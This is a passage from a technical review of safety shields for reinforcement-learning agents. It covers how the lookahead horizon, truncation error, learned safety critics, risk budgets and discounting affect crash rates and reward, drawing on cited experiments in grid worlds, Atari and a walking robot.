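They then estimated the final policy's average reward from 1,000 episodes and used PRISM to calculate the probability of an unsafe episode. Each cell below gives that probability, then the average reward. Every environment has its own reward scale, so rewards are comparable only within a column.

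| Horizon | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.2%, 14.50 | 3.1%, 6.42 | 3.3%, 48.50 | 40.1%, 9.57 | 47.1%, 24.61 |
| 12 | 8.2%, 14.78 | 3.8%, 5.90 | 3.4%, 54.81 | 40.1%, 9.57 | 33.3%, 23.16 |
| 25 | 8.3%, 14.89 | 4.2%, 5.71 | 3.7%, 56.31 | 40.1%, 9.57 | 21.5%, 22.16 |
| 50 | 8.3%, 14.89 | 4.9%, 4.67 | 3.4%, 57.12 | 40.1%, 9.57 | 13.2%, 19.36 |
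| 75 | 8.3%, 14.89 | 4.4%, 4.39 | 3.7%, 56.35 | 40.1%, 9.57 | 6.9%, 13.55 |
| 100 | 8.3%, 14.89 | 4.4%, 5.27 | 3.7%, 57.05 | 0.0%, 5.12 | 4.0%, 8.27 |
| 125 | 8.3%, 14.89 | 4.0%, 5.37 | 3.7%, 57.09 | 0.0%, 5.12 | 2.7%, 5.21 |
| 150 | 8.3%, 14.89 | 3.6%, 5.14 | 3.9%, 57.07 | 0.0%, 5.12 | 2.5%, 3.81 |
| 175 | 8.3%, 14.89 | 3.6%, 5.42 | 3.7%, 57.19 | 0.0%, 5.12 | 2.0%, 2.90 |
| 200 | 8.3%, 14.89 | 3.1%, 5.33 | 3.6%, 57.18 | 0.0%, 5.12 | 1.5%, 1.24 |

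These figures describe trained policies, and accidents during training may follow a different pattern. While learning, the agent ignored the shield on 5% of its steps and picked at random from all actions, including blocked ones. Brorholt and colleagues don't report training accidents for each horizon.

### Fewer crashes and less reward near a gravity well

In the gravity environment, the agent earns reward by visiting a series of checkpoints near a gravity well. The well may pull the agent inwards at any step, and is more likely to do so the closer the agent is. Later checkpoints are more dangerous. The agent can end the episode early by leaving through one of two exits.

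Without a shield, the trained agent earned 30.35 units of reward and crashed in 99.2% of episodes. A horizon of only six steps cut the crash rate to 47.1%, and longer horizons kept reducing it, down to 1.5% at 200 steps. As the horizon grew, the agent gave up more reward for each percentage point of crash risk it avoided. The loss was about 0.15 units per point between horizons of 6 and 50, 1.2 between 50 and 100, and 2.8 between 100 and 200.

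With a horizon of 6, nearly half the episodes ended in a crash, even though the threshold was 5% throughout. Either truncating the horizon or keeping no record of past risks could cause this. A longer horizon brought the crash rate below 5% without such a record, so truncation was probably the main cause here.

A lower threshold might have had a similar effect. Brorholt and colleagues used the same threshold in all 21 configurations they tested, so their results can't show whether a horizon of 12 with a threshold of, say, 1% would have prevented as many crashes while losing less reward. In their brief discussion of the horizon, they note that the gravity environment is less safe with a short lookahead, but they don't discuss the lost reward.

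### How much of the lost reward came from caution about the model?

Brorholt and colleagues also built a shield from the true probabilities, which the learning agent could not see. With this shield, the agent earned a reward of 19.86 in the gravity environment and crashed in 4.5% of episodes. With learned ranges and the default horizon of 100, it earned 8.27 and crashed in 4.0%. Accurate probabilities therefore more than doubled the reward at almost the same crash rate.

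This suggests that most of the reward lost at a horizon of 100 came from caution about the probabilities rather than from looking further ahead. With learned ranges, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 100 cut the reward by 16.3 units. The agent with the true-model shield earned only 4.8 units less than the agent with learned ranges and a horizon of 6. On that comparison, caution accounts for about 70% of the loss. This estimate is rough because a true-model shield with a horizon of 6 might have allowed a reward above 24.61, and the paper gives no figure for it.

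A little caution at each step can add up to a lot over a long horizon. In the canoe example, suppose the true chance of a stroke going the wrong way is 50%, but the designer knows only that it lies between 45% and 55%. The threshold is 30%. With a horizon of 5, a cautious shield that assumes 55% allows the same 33 of the canoe's 38 actions as a shield that uses the true figure. With no limit on the horizon, the shield that uses the true figure allows 11 actions, five of which are drifts. The cautious shield allows only one, paddling from distance 19. Everywhere else, its fallback permits only paddling, so the agent never drifts and earns nothing.

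More data narrows the ranges, but a long horizon needs a lot of it. The default estimator in these experiments gives the starting range a weight of up to 10 observations. Suppose the upper limit for a crash starts at 100%, and the agent then takes the action 10,000 times without crashing. The upper limit falls to 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. If that limit applies at every step, the computed risk is 4.9% over 50 steps and 9.5% over 100. The shield would allow the action with a horizon of 50 and block it with a horizon of 100.

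Some estimators are more cautious still. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* sets the width of each range so that the whole model is correct with a chosen probability. The range extends on either side of the estimate by

η = √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ),

where N is the number of times the data includes the action, and δ is the permitted chance of error for one transition. If a designer shares a total error of 10% among 10,000 transitions, δ is 0.00001. After 10,000 observations, η is still 2.5 percentage points. A hazard that never once occurred in the data could then have a computed risk of 2.5% per step, or 92% over 100 steps.

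Brorholt and colleagues also tested a version of this estimator with a horizon of 100. In the gravity environment the agent never crashed, but its average reward was −2.56, so the penalties for moving exceeded anything it earned. The average reward therefore fell from 19.86 with exact probabilities to 8.27 with moderately wide ranges and −2.56 with very wide ones. Because the horizon is the same in all three cases, this is better evidence for the effect of caution than the rough division above.

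The timing of shield updates also mattered. With a horizon of 100, updating every 250 episodes gave a reward of −2.32 and no crashes, while updating every 2,000 episodes gave a reward of 12.92 and a crash rate of 8.2%. An early update uses little data, so the shield is probably too cautious for the agent to collect the data that would relax it. This may explain some of the caution at long horizons.

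Caution may also explain why reward kept falling beyond 100 steps. An agent is safe after it reaches an exit, so with the true probabilities its lowest achievable risk should level off once the horizon is long enough for it to get there. With pessimistic probabilities, the trip looks longer and more dangerous, so the computed risk may keep rising. Running the true-model shield at 150 and 200 steps would test this explanation.

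### Why did the crossroads result change so abruptly?

In the crossroads environment, the agent's first choice commits it to one of two roads for 100 steps. One is safe, and the other is more rewarding but carries a risk of an accident. With horizons up to 75, the trained agent took the dangerous road and had an accident in 40.1% of episodes, just as it did without a shield. With horizons of 100 or more, it took the safe road and had no accidents, but it earned 4.45 fewer units of reward, a drop of nearly half.

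One would expect a delayed trap to produce an abrupt change, because the agent makes no later choice that a moving window could correct. The shield either detects enough of the risk at the first step or does not affect the outcome.

It is harder to explain why the change came so late. Brorholt and colleagues say that each step on the dangerous road carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. If that risk were constant, it would have to be about 0.51% per step to produce a total of 40.1%. The cumulative risk would then pass 5% after 11 steps, so a shield with a horizon of 12 would already have blocked the road. A shield that assumes the least favourable probabilities would have blocked it at an even shorter horizon.

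Most of the risk must therefore fall near the end of the road. If the computed risk over 75 steps was at most 5%, and the shield did not underestimate it, at least 35 of the 40.1 percentage points came later. Brorholt and colleagues say the environment illustrates "deferred risk", which fits this reading, but they give no figures for the hazard at each point on the road.

Accidents may even be impossible on the first part of the road. The shield starts with the set of possible transitions and a wide probability range for each uncertain one, so it would initially block the dangerous road if the agent could slip near the beginning. The agent would then take that road only through random exploration, in about 25 of the first 1,000 episodes. With the starting range assumed earlier, the upper limit for a slip would still be 29% per step after 25 accident-free trips and 3.8% after 250, which gives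 risks of 81% and 18% over five steps. A shield with a horizon of 6 would therefore have kept blocking the road throughout the 10,000 training episodes, but the one in the experiment allowed the agent to take it.

The fallback can't explain the result either. The safe road always meets the threshold, so the shield doesn't need its fallback in the first state.

Deferred risk would also explain why the agent did not learn to avoid the road, even though Brorholt and colleagues gave it a strong penalty for accidents. They suggest that frequent positive rewards outweighed the penalty. Discounting probably contributed, because with their discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 75 steps away has only 0.04% of its full weight in the first decision.

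### Where the horizon made little difference

The results are identical from a horizon of 25 onwards because aircraft episodes last 20 steps. They match to the last digit, which suggests that the repetitions used the same random numbers at every horizon. Shorter horizons slightly reduced the agent's reward but did not make it less safe. The unsafe rate stayed above 8%, despite the 5% threshold, because this shield used its fallback most of the time.

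In the antlion environment, an ant has to walk around a stationary predator to reach a goal, and it may slip towards the predator when it gets close. A six-step horizon gave the highest reward and an unsafe rate of 3.1%, and longer horizons did not lower that rate. A stationary predator is dangerous only at close range, so looking further ahead does little to improve the shield.

The antlion's unsafe rate rose to 4.9% at a horizon of 50 before returning to 3.1% at 200. Truncation can't cause this rise, because a longer horizon never makes an absolute threshold more lenient for a fixed model. The rise could come from the fallback, differences in what the agent explored, or chance. The paper reports an average for each horizon but no measure of spread, so differences of one or two percentage points deserve little weight.

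The sinkholes environment has several goals of different value and several holes to avoid. The unsafe rate stayed between 3.3% and 3.9%, but the reward rose from 48.50 at a horizon of 6 to 56.31 at 25, the opposite of the reward trend near the gravity well. Brorholt and colleagues note that the goals are far apart, so the result depends heavily on which route the agent happens to find. They don't explain why a short horizon would lead to worse routes.

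### Looking a few frames ahead in video games

Experiments with Atari games also show that the value of a longer horizon depends on the danger. The shield of Giacobbe and colleagues runs the game's emulator forward, without calculating probabilities, and forbids an action if every possible continuation within the horizon leads to a violation. If all actions fail this test, the agent keeps its original choice. With 18 possible actions per step, there may be 5,832 continuations to check at a horizon of 3, 1.9 million at 5 and 3.6 trillion at 10. The shield usually checks far fewer, because it tries the agent's preferred moves first and looks for alternatives only if those lead to a violation.

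Three steps were enough to fix the simple violations, but Giacobbe and colleagues used a horizon of 5 for their main results. They tested two trained agents, named DQN and IQN after their learning methods, and ran each game from 30 starting positions. With the shield, both agents satisfied all the properties that the paper calls shallow, without further training. The shield also fixed the remaining violations of some harder properties that the agents already satisfied in most runs.

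Looking ahead five steps did not help with the other properties. Of the 43 safety properties, DQN violated 26 and IQN violated 21 in every run, with or without the shield. Preventing some violations, such as a bowling throw that misses every pin, would require a far longer horizon.

The Atari agents earned slightly more reward on average with the shield than without it, unlike the agent near the gravity well, which lost reward. One likely reason is that the horizon was short. Another is that the emulator copies the game exactly, so the shield did not have to account for uncertain probabilities.

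Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man experiment is older and gives less direct evidence. With one ghost, the agent won 84% of its games with the shield and 4% without it. With four ghosts, the win rate was 0% in both cases. Jansen and colleagues attribute this failure to the ghosts encircling the agent.

However, they used ten steps in every maze, so their results compare runs with and without a shield but don't compare different horizons. The four-ghost maze was also much larger, and the player has to survive until it has eaten every dot, so the longer game could have contributed to the losses. A run with a horizon of 15 or 20 in the same maze would have helped separate these causes, though it would have required much more computation.

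### A walking robot and a learned predictor

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (October 2026), Ju, Peters and Arenz trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk despite pushes, uneven ground and random errors in its movements, and found that a middle horizon worked best. A robot may scuff a foot and fall only several steps later, so looking one step ahead can miss the problem.

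Ju and colleagues use a neural network to predict risk instead of calculating it from a model. The network learns from recorded attempts to predict whether a robot will stay upright for the next H steps, and the shield adjusts the robot's movement slightly when the prediction gets worse. They tested H at 1, 10, 25 and 50. A horizon of 25 gave the most consistent results and a higher reward than 50. They conclude that longer horizons are better for catching delayed falls, but make the network harder to train and may make it too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

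This is partly because the network learns from recordings in which the states in the H steps before each fall are labelled unsafe. With H = 50, these can include many states in which the robot was still walking normally and could have avoided the fall. Ju and colleagues give less weight to states further from the fall, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The predictions also depend on how the robot behaved in the recordings, whereas v_k assumes the safest behaviour, so a horizon of 25 here can't be used to choose k for a shield that uses a model.

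Reward fell at long horizons for both this robot and the gravity environment, and in both cases the shield had to learn about the danger from limited data. Shields with exact models would provide a useful comparison, but researchers rarely test several horizons, even where doing so would take little computing time. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines risk over a finite number of steps, then sets that number to infinity in all three of its experiments. On a slippery 50 × 50 grid with holes, the software computed the infinite-horizon shield in about 15 seconds on a laptop.

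## What can stand in for the steps beyond the horizon?

A shield's truncation error comes entirely from the zero it assigns to states that aren't yet unsafe when its window ends. A better number there would give a better result. Write g(s) for the risk that the shield assigns to state s at the end of the window. The recursion is then

w_0(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and g(s) otherwise,

w_k(s) = min_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) · w_{k−1}(s′),

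where unsafe states keep the value 1. If g is zero everywhere, w_k is the ordinary k-step risk. If g is the eventual risk, so is w_k at every horizon, and the shield needs to look only one step ahead.

Even a crude guess can help. Suppose a designer who knows little about the canoe's river sets g to 50% everywhere except at the bank, where it is zero. With k = 5, the computed risk from distance 5 rises from 3.1% to 51.6%, closer to the true 75%. From distance 19, however, the same guess gives a risk of 15.6% when the true risk is 5%, so the shield could block actions it should allow.

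The four main ways to improve on guessing are to require that the window end in a certified safe set, to learn g from experience, to compute the eventual risk in full, and to discount later risk until it hardly matters.

### Requiring every plan to end somewhere safe

The strictest choice sets g to 0 in the certified safe set C and to 1 everywhere else, as in the upper bound u_k. Control engineers use this idea in predictive safety filters, which allow an action only if it begins a complete plan that avoids unsafe states and ends in C. Model predictive shielding is similar. As Ascari and colleagues describe it, the shield looks ahead while the agent operates and switches to a safe backup when it can't certify the proposed action.

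Suppose first that every action has one known result. The filter then works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the filter searches for a valid k-step plan that starts with it.
2. If the search succeeds, the agent takes the action and the filter stores the rest of the plan.
3. If the search fails, the agent takes the next action from the stored plan instead.

A valid plan now guarantees a valid plan at the next step. After the first action, k − 1 actions remain, and they lead to C. Every state in C has an action that keeps the agent in C, so the filter can add that action to the end to make a k-step plan again. An agent that starts with a valid plan therefore always has one, even if every later search fails.

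This argument doesn't work for a plan that only avoids unsafe states for k steps, because there may be no safe action to add at the end. When the canoe enters the side channel, it is eight steps from going over the waterfall, so it has a safe seven-step plan. After one step, it is only seven steps from going over, so it no longer has a safe seven-step plan.

Suppose the car that can slow by 5 metres per second every second is travelling at 20 metres per second, 45 metres from a wall, and its shield acts every tenth of a second. C contains the states in which the car is stationary. With a horizon of 50 steps, the filter allows two more steps at full speed and blocks the third, which would leave the car 39 metres from the wall when it needs 40 to stop. The stored plan then stops it one metre from the wall. An ordinary shield with k = 10 allows full speed until the car is 17 metres from the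 wall, and the car then hits the wall at about 15 metres per second despite full braking.

With k = 10, the filter could not help a car already travelling at 20 metres per second, since no ten-step plan would bring it to a stop. But if the car started from rest, the filter would never let it exceed 4.5 metres per second, so the short horizon would lower the car's speed without making it less safe.

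Random disturbances make a valid plan harder to find. If the disturbances have known limits, the filter can require a plan that works for the worst disturbance within those limits. The plan must then include a response to every possible outcome, but the argument for extending it is the same. No such plan exists for the canoe at any distance from 1 to 19, because every stroke might go the wrong way.

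If disturbances can be arbitrarily strong, no plan can withstand all of them. A designer could ignore gusts above a certain strength, but over a long run the agent will probably meet a stronger one. The agent may survive that gust, but it may no longer have a valid plan.

Another option is to accept a plan that reaches C with high enough probability. The guarantee of a valid plan at every later step then holds only on average. With a long horizon and a threshold of 6%, the filter lets the canoe paddle from distance 19, where the risk is about 5%. Half the time the canoe reaches the bank. Otherwise it is at distance 18 with a risk of about 10%, and no plan meets the threshold. The original plan's overall risk is still 5%, but a filter that reapplies the threshold in every state doesn't track that total.

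This remedy also requires a model, a certified safe set and often a backup controller. Braking is an obvious backup for a car, as *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes, but many tasks have no equivalent.

### Adding a learned estimate to short simulations

A designer who can't identify a safe set can have the agent learn g. The learned function, called a safety critic, estimates the future danger from a given state. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding* combines such a critic with rollouts in a learned world model. It also trains a task policy, which pursues reward, and a backup policy, which only tries to avoid violations.

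Before each action, the shield runs 512 simulations of the proposed action followed by about 15 steps of the task policy. A violation on step t incurs a fixed penalty multiplied by γ^(t−1), where γ is a discount factor. The shield adds up the discounted penalties in each rollout, then adds a critic's estimate of the discounted penalties after the rollout ends. It trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because critics of this kind tend to overestimate.

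A rollout passes if its total cost is less than that of a violation on step 30. The critic thus extends the window from 15 steps to 30 without simulating the extra steps, over which errors in the world model would accumulate. The shield accepts the action if at least 99% of the rollouts pass, so at most five of the 512 may fail. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The 1% limit on failures is the allowed risk of 10% minus nine percentage points for estimation error.

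The test works well when a violation after step 15 is either almost certain or very unlikely, but less well when the probability is in between. Suppose γ is 0.99, so a rollout passes if its cost is below 75% of the penalty. If every rollout ends in a state with a 50% chance of a violation on the next step, an accurate critic adds 50% of the penalty. All 512 rollouts pass, and the shield computes a risk of zero.

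The paper's guarantees cover the rollouts and assume that the critic is accurate. With a perfect model, 512 rollouts would put the estimated risk within nine percentage points of the true value with 99.95% probability. That probability drops to about 75% with a learned model. For a 30-step window, even this requires the model's next-state predictions to be within 0.3 percentage points of the truth everywhere.

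For a grid with four actions and four possible next cells, reaching such accuracy by counting outcomes would take about 11.5 million trials of each action in each cell, according to the paper's formula, allowing a 5% chance of error. The practical system used neural networks to learn from the pixels of Atari games, where the formula doesn't apply.

In 2023, the paper compared this shield with DreamerV3, the same world-model agent without a shield, and with a version of DreamerV3 that penalized violations. These are the total violations over 10 million steps of training, with each agent's best score in the last two columns:

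| Game | No shield | Penalty | Shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

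The shield reduced violations in every game, by between 21% in Enduro and 97% in Kung Fu Master. It also raised the best score in three games, probably because avoiding violations helps a player survive. In Enduro, however, two agents without world models or shields had fewer violations than the shielded agent.

Each result comes from a single training run. The tests also didn't include a shield with rollouts but no critic, so they can't show how much the extension from 15 steps to 30 contributed. Thousands of violations remained in every game, partly because the agent had to learn its model, critics and backup policy from scratch.

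### Judging a whole behaviour

Ascari and colleagues instead estimate whether an entire behaviour will end safely. Their method, Probabilistic Option Shielding, uses options, which are behaviours that last several steps and have their own stopping rules, such as driving to the next junction. The critic learns the probability that the agent will complete each option without a violation.

Let S(s, o) be the probability that option o will end safely from state s. Then

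S(s, o) = the average of p · [β + (1 − β) · S(s′, o)],

where p is the probability that the current action is safe, β is the probability that the option stops at the next state s′, and the average covers the possible actions and next states. A set of logical rules supplies p from sensor readings. After each step, the critic moves its estimate for the previous state towards the right-hand side, using the state that the agent actually reached and its own estimate for that state. It doesn't need a transition model. If every option stops within N steps, the formula has exactly one solution.

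The formula counts no risk after an option stops, so it still truncates, but at the end of a behaviour instead of after a fixed number of steps. The computed risk therefore depends on the choice of options. For the canoe, an option that follows the side channel to its end includes the waterfall and has a risk of 100%, while one that stops just inside the channel has a risk of zero.

The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. It doesn't block options outright, and it changes nothing if every option is equally dangerous. If the agent is equally likely to choose an option that is 90% safe and one that is 30% safe, the shield changes those chances to 75% and 25%, which lowers the overall risk from 40% to 25%.

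Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city, where the agent had to reach a goal without driving into pedestrians. On a 23 × 23 map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action, so an attempt to stop or turn near pedestrians could fail. The agent committed 98% fewer violations than with a one-step shield when the critic was trained beforehand, and 75% fewer when the critic learned during the task.

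The 75% figure is more relevant for a system with no earlier data, because training a critic in advance requires collecting experience first. Part of the improvement may come from using options, since the one-step shield had to choose individual actions. The critic that learned during the task reduced violations by about 80% compared with agents that used the same options but relied on penalties or a cost constraint.

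On a larger 43 × 43 map, the one-step shield also had few violations, but its agent never learned to reach the goal. The option shield solved the task, and its online version had 83% fewer violations than the agent with a cost constraint. All results are averages of ten runs. The rules were correct and the sensors had no noise, so the experiments didn't test what happens when p is wrong.

### When the learned estimate is wrong

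An error in g matters less if runs are usually decided within the window. For a fixed policy, the error in the computed risk is at most the largest error in g multiplied by the probability that the run is still undecided when the window ends. Suppose a critic's risk estimates for a canoeist who only paddles are off by up to ten percentage points. From distance 5, the computed risk is off by at most 7.4 points with k = 20, 2.6 points with k = 100 and 0.8 points with k = 200.

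This limit helps only if the designer knows how wrong the critic can be. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding* assumes an accurate critic. Ascari and colleagues prove that the correct option values exist and are unique, but they don't prove that a neural network will find them. If a critic estimates zero for a danger absent from its training data, the shield is no better than one with a truncated horizon. If it overestimates a danger, the shield may steer the agent away from the experience that would correct the estimate.

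A critic's initial values can therefore matter. In a version that stores its estimates in a table, Ascari and colleagues start every option at a 50% chance of being safe. This estimate is too low for a harmless option and too high for a fatal one, and it doesn't change until the agent tries the option or learns about it from recorded data.

### Computing the eventual risk and giving the agent a budget

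When the model is known and of moderate size, a shield can use the eventual risk as g. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* computes an upper bound b(s) on that risk before training. It also gives the agent a risk budget for the whole run, because a memoryless shield can allow one risk after another even when it calculates each one correctly.

The budget, q, is part of the state and starts at the overall limit. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it must also choose a budget q′(s′) for every possible next state. The shield accepts these choices if

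Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q, and q′(s′) ≥ b(s′) for every s′.

The next budgets can't exceed the current one on average, and each must cover the risk the agent can't avoid. If the agent chooses randomly between actions, the average includes that choice too.

The eventual risk from a state with budget q is at most q, which follows by induction on the number of steps. An unsafe state has b = 1, so its budget must be 1, and every other state has a zero-step risk of 0, so the claim holds for zero steps. If it holds for n steps, the risk within n + 1 steps is at most the average of the next budgets, which is at most q. The risk within any number of steps is therefore at most q, and so is the eventual risk.

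The agent also always has a permitted action. It can take the safest action according to b and give each next state s′ the budget b(s′), because the method requires that b not rise on average under that action.

If the canoe starts at distance 15 with a limit of 30%, one drift uses up the five percentage points it has to spare. The agent can instead paddle first, giving up that drift for a chance at two. It can then assign 30% to both distance 14 and distance 16. At distance 14, this covers only the unavoidable risk. At distance 16, the unavoidable risk is 20%, so the canoe can drift twice.

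Choosing budgets in advance also avoids the problem of the coin toss and the two rooms. With a limit of 50%, the agent could, before the toss, assign a budget of 100% to room 1 and zero to room 2. The shield would then allow the fatal action in room 1 and block it in room 2.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that the shield keeps the agent within its limit both during and after training. With the exact eventual risk, the best policy under the shield also earns as much reward as any safe policy can. The tests used these environments:

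| Environment | States | Steps per episode | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 0.1% |
| Colour bomb, small grid | 81 | 100 | 5% |
| Colour bomb, larger grid | 900 | 250 | 5% |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 600 | 1% |
| Pac-Man with one ghost | Over 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

The shielded agents stayed within the limits throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for learning to satisfy a constraint. They generally learned a little more slowly than an unshielded agent. The difference was larger in the bridge problems, where the unshielded agent headed straight for the goal while the shielded one had to find a safe route. The paper reports that learning took at most 100,000 steps.

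Computing the eventual risk is quick for known models of this size, but the designer must know every transition probability that affects safety, which is harder.

### Removing the horizon when the probabilities are unknown

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the budget method to models learned from data. The extended method estimates a range for each transition probability and computes the budgets using the worst values in those ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield permits stays within the risk limit, with no fixed horizon. The experiments used ranges chosen to meet this condition with 95% confidence.

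The ranges come from the Clopper–Pearson formula, which gives tight limits for rare events. For the hazard that never occurred in 10,000 observations, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.12% per step, compared with 2.5% from offline shielding at the same permitted chance of error. This lowers the computed risk over 100 steps from 92% to 11.5%.

Over an unlimited horizon, however, even that small hazard adds up to certainty if it applies everywhere, so the shield's model must rule out some transitions. The designer can supply the model's graph or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

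If that minimum is 1% and an action has produced the same result in about 1,215 trials, the formula puts the probability of that result above 99%. Any unseen transition would then have a probability below 1%, which the assumed minimum rules out. If the true minimum is lower than the designer assumed, the shield may miss a dangerous transition.

The experiments sampled every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times, in two versions each of the media, colour bomb and Pac-Man environments. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the worst-case risk at the start exceeded the limit when there were too few samples, so no shield was possible. As the samples increased, the ranges narrowed and the agents earned more reward, until their results were close to those with a known model.

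The robust shields met their safety limits in the tests, while shields that used point estimates often exceeded theirs with small or moderate samples. But each evaluation had only 15 episodes, and an agent with a 5% risk of a violation per episode has a 46% chance of completing all 15 without one. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of safety than the measured rates.

Collecting the data may be harder than computing the shield. A grid with 400 cells and four actions would need 32 million samples at the highest setting, including samples of dangerous actions. The method therefore suits tasks with a good simulator or extensive past records better than tasks where the agent must have accidents to learn.

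### Discounting later risk

A shield can discount risk the way an agent discounts reward, so that a violation t steps away counts γ^t as much as an immediate one. The calculation needs no fixed horizon, because events in the distant future have almost no weight.

This is a gradual form of truncation. Imagine a calculation that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ and ignores everything later. It is still running after t steps with probability γ^t, the same as the discount. For a fixed policy, the discounted risk is therefore an average of k-step risks over a random horizon:

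discounted risk = Σ (1 − γ) · γ^k · (risk within k steps),

where the sum runs over every k from zero upwards. The average horizon is γ/(1 − γ), or 99 steps when γ is 0.99.

A canoeist paddling from distance 5 has an eventual risk of 75%, but a discounted risk of 48.6% with γ = 0.99 and 58.7% with γ = 0.995. With γ = 0.99, discounting still detects the danger in the side channel, because a certain fall nine steps away counts as a 91% risk. But with a threshold of 5%, the shield would allow an action that leads to a certain fall 299 or more steps later.

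In return, discounting makes the calculation converge at a predictable rate without a certified safe set. With γ = 0.99, it comes within one percentage point of the discounted risk after 459 steps in any model. Discounting also makes the risk easier to learn from experience, and *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses it for this purpose.

Their method needs no model. It limits the expected discounted cost of a run, where each unsafe step adds to the cost, and includes the remaining budget in the state. A critic estimates the lowest cost the agent can achieve after each action. If the agent's intended choice would exceed the budget, the shield substitutes the action with the lowest estimated cost just often enough to keep the expected cost within the budget. For example, ignoring the discount, if the intended choice has an expected cost of 12, the safest action has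 a cost of 4 and the budget is 10, the shield uses the safest action 25% of the time.

An error in the critic can affect the budget at every step. Let Δ be the critic's largest error. Each budget update uses two of its estimates, one for the current action and one for the next state. In the proof, the possible excess cost after n steps therefore follows

f_n = 2γΔ + γ · f_{n−1},

which approaches 2γΔ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 198 times the critic's error. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also state the bound as 2Δ/(1 − γ), or 200 times the error, because they scale the cost slightly differently. In a remark they give a factor of only γ/(1 − γ), or 99, which seems to leave out the 2.

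A larger γ includes more of the later risk but also magnifies the critic's errors, in proportion to the average horizon. The experiments used γ = 0.995 for costs, so the factor was 398. In the worst case, a critic error of 0.025 could then lead to about ten extra units of cost, as much as the entire limit in four of the six test environments. The actual excess may be much smaller.

The tests used simulated robots that had to run, circle or reach a goal, with three training runs for each. The two running robots stayed within their cost limits throughout training, and the two circling robots did so after an early period. In the goal tasks, the average cost was mostly within the limit, but part of the spread between runs was above it. Several less safe methods earned more reward in these tasks. A million steps of training took about four hours on one graphics processor.

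The proof that the method can reach the best safe reward covers only deterministic environments. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that, in random ones, the agent could learn how to divide its budget among the possible outcomes.

### How the four approaches compare

| Approach | Model needed | Guarantee | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End in a certified safe set | Known model with limits on disturbances | No violations, if the agent starts with a valid plan | A search before each action that is long enough to reach the set | Blocks useful actions if the set is too far away, and loses its guarantee after an unexpectedly large disturbance |
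| Learn the later risk | No transition model in advance, but a way to recognize unsafe states or actions | None unless the critic is accurate | Experience to train the critic, which may include violations | Misses dangers that the critic underestimates |
| Compute the eventual risk and carry a budget | Known probabilities, or ranges learned from data | Total risk within the limit, at a stated confidence if the model is learned | Listing every safety-relevant state and, for a learned model, sampling every action | Can't handle very large models, may have too little data to build a shield, and can miss a danger if the model omits a transition |
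| Discount later risk | None | Expected discounted cost within the limit, plus up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the critic's error | Training a critic and a backup policy | Gives little weight to distant violations and can magnify the critic's errors |

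## How should the horizon be chosen?

The horizon k should be long enough to cover the slowest-developing danger, but short enough for the model to stay accurate and the computation to finish in time. If no horizon meets both requirements, any horizon that is short enough will miss some dangers, and the designer has to change something other than the horizon.

### How slow can a danger be?

For a trap, the lower limit on the horizon is the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the violation. In a deterministic model, a backward search from the unsafe states finds this delay. In a probabilistic model, the designer can record the first horizon at which each action's risk exceeds the threshold and take the largest of these horizons. The upper bound from the three-way rule then shows whether any other action's risk could exceed the threshold at a longer horizon.

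Without such a model, the designer can estimate the horizon by adding up the physical delays, such as braking time and response time. The car that needs 4 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second needs 8 seconds on a wet road that halves the braking force, and 8.5 seconds if the brakes take half a second to respond. A shield that acts ten times a second needs a horizon of about 85 steps to cover this. If it acts twenty times a second, it needs about 170 steps, so a designer who changes the control rate must also change k.

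Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the mission time, the expected battery life, or the time a safety procedure requires. The mission time covers every possible violation if the agent is out of danger when the mission ends. Battery life works for a drone that can't recharge, provided the model counts running out of charge in the air as a violation.

The length of a safety procedure is a less reliable guide, because the agent may not be able to start it. For instance, if the drone with charge for 60 steps flies out over a wide lake, its battery runs out 30 steps after it decides to fly too far to return. A horizon of 20 steps, the time it might need to land, would be too short to show the battery running out when the drone makes that decision.

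### What accident logs leave out

Past violations can also show how long dangers take to develop. The designer replays each violation in a simulator, starting from earlier and earlier states, until the safest available behaviour avoids it. This delay is the number of steps from that starting state to the original violation.

Counting the steps before a crash in the log can give too short a horizon. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 39 metres from a wall, can no longer stop in time. It hits the wall after about 2 seconds if it doesn't brake, or after 3.4 seconds if it brakes fully. At ten steps a second, a log of cars that never braked would give a horizon of 20. The shield's horizon must be 34, because v_k assumes the safest behaviour, which here is full braking, and a braking car has not yet hit the wall after 33 steps.

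Rare delays may not appear in the log. If 1% of violations have a very long delay, there is a 37% chance that a log of 100 violations contains none of them. The designer would need a log of 299 violations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

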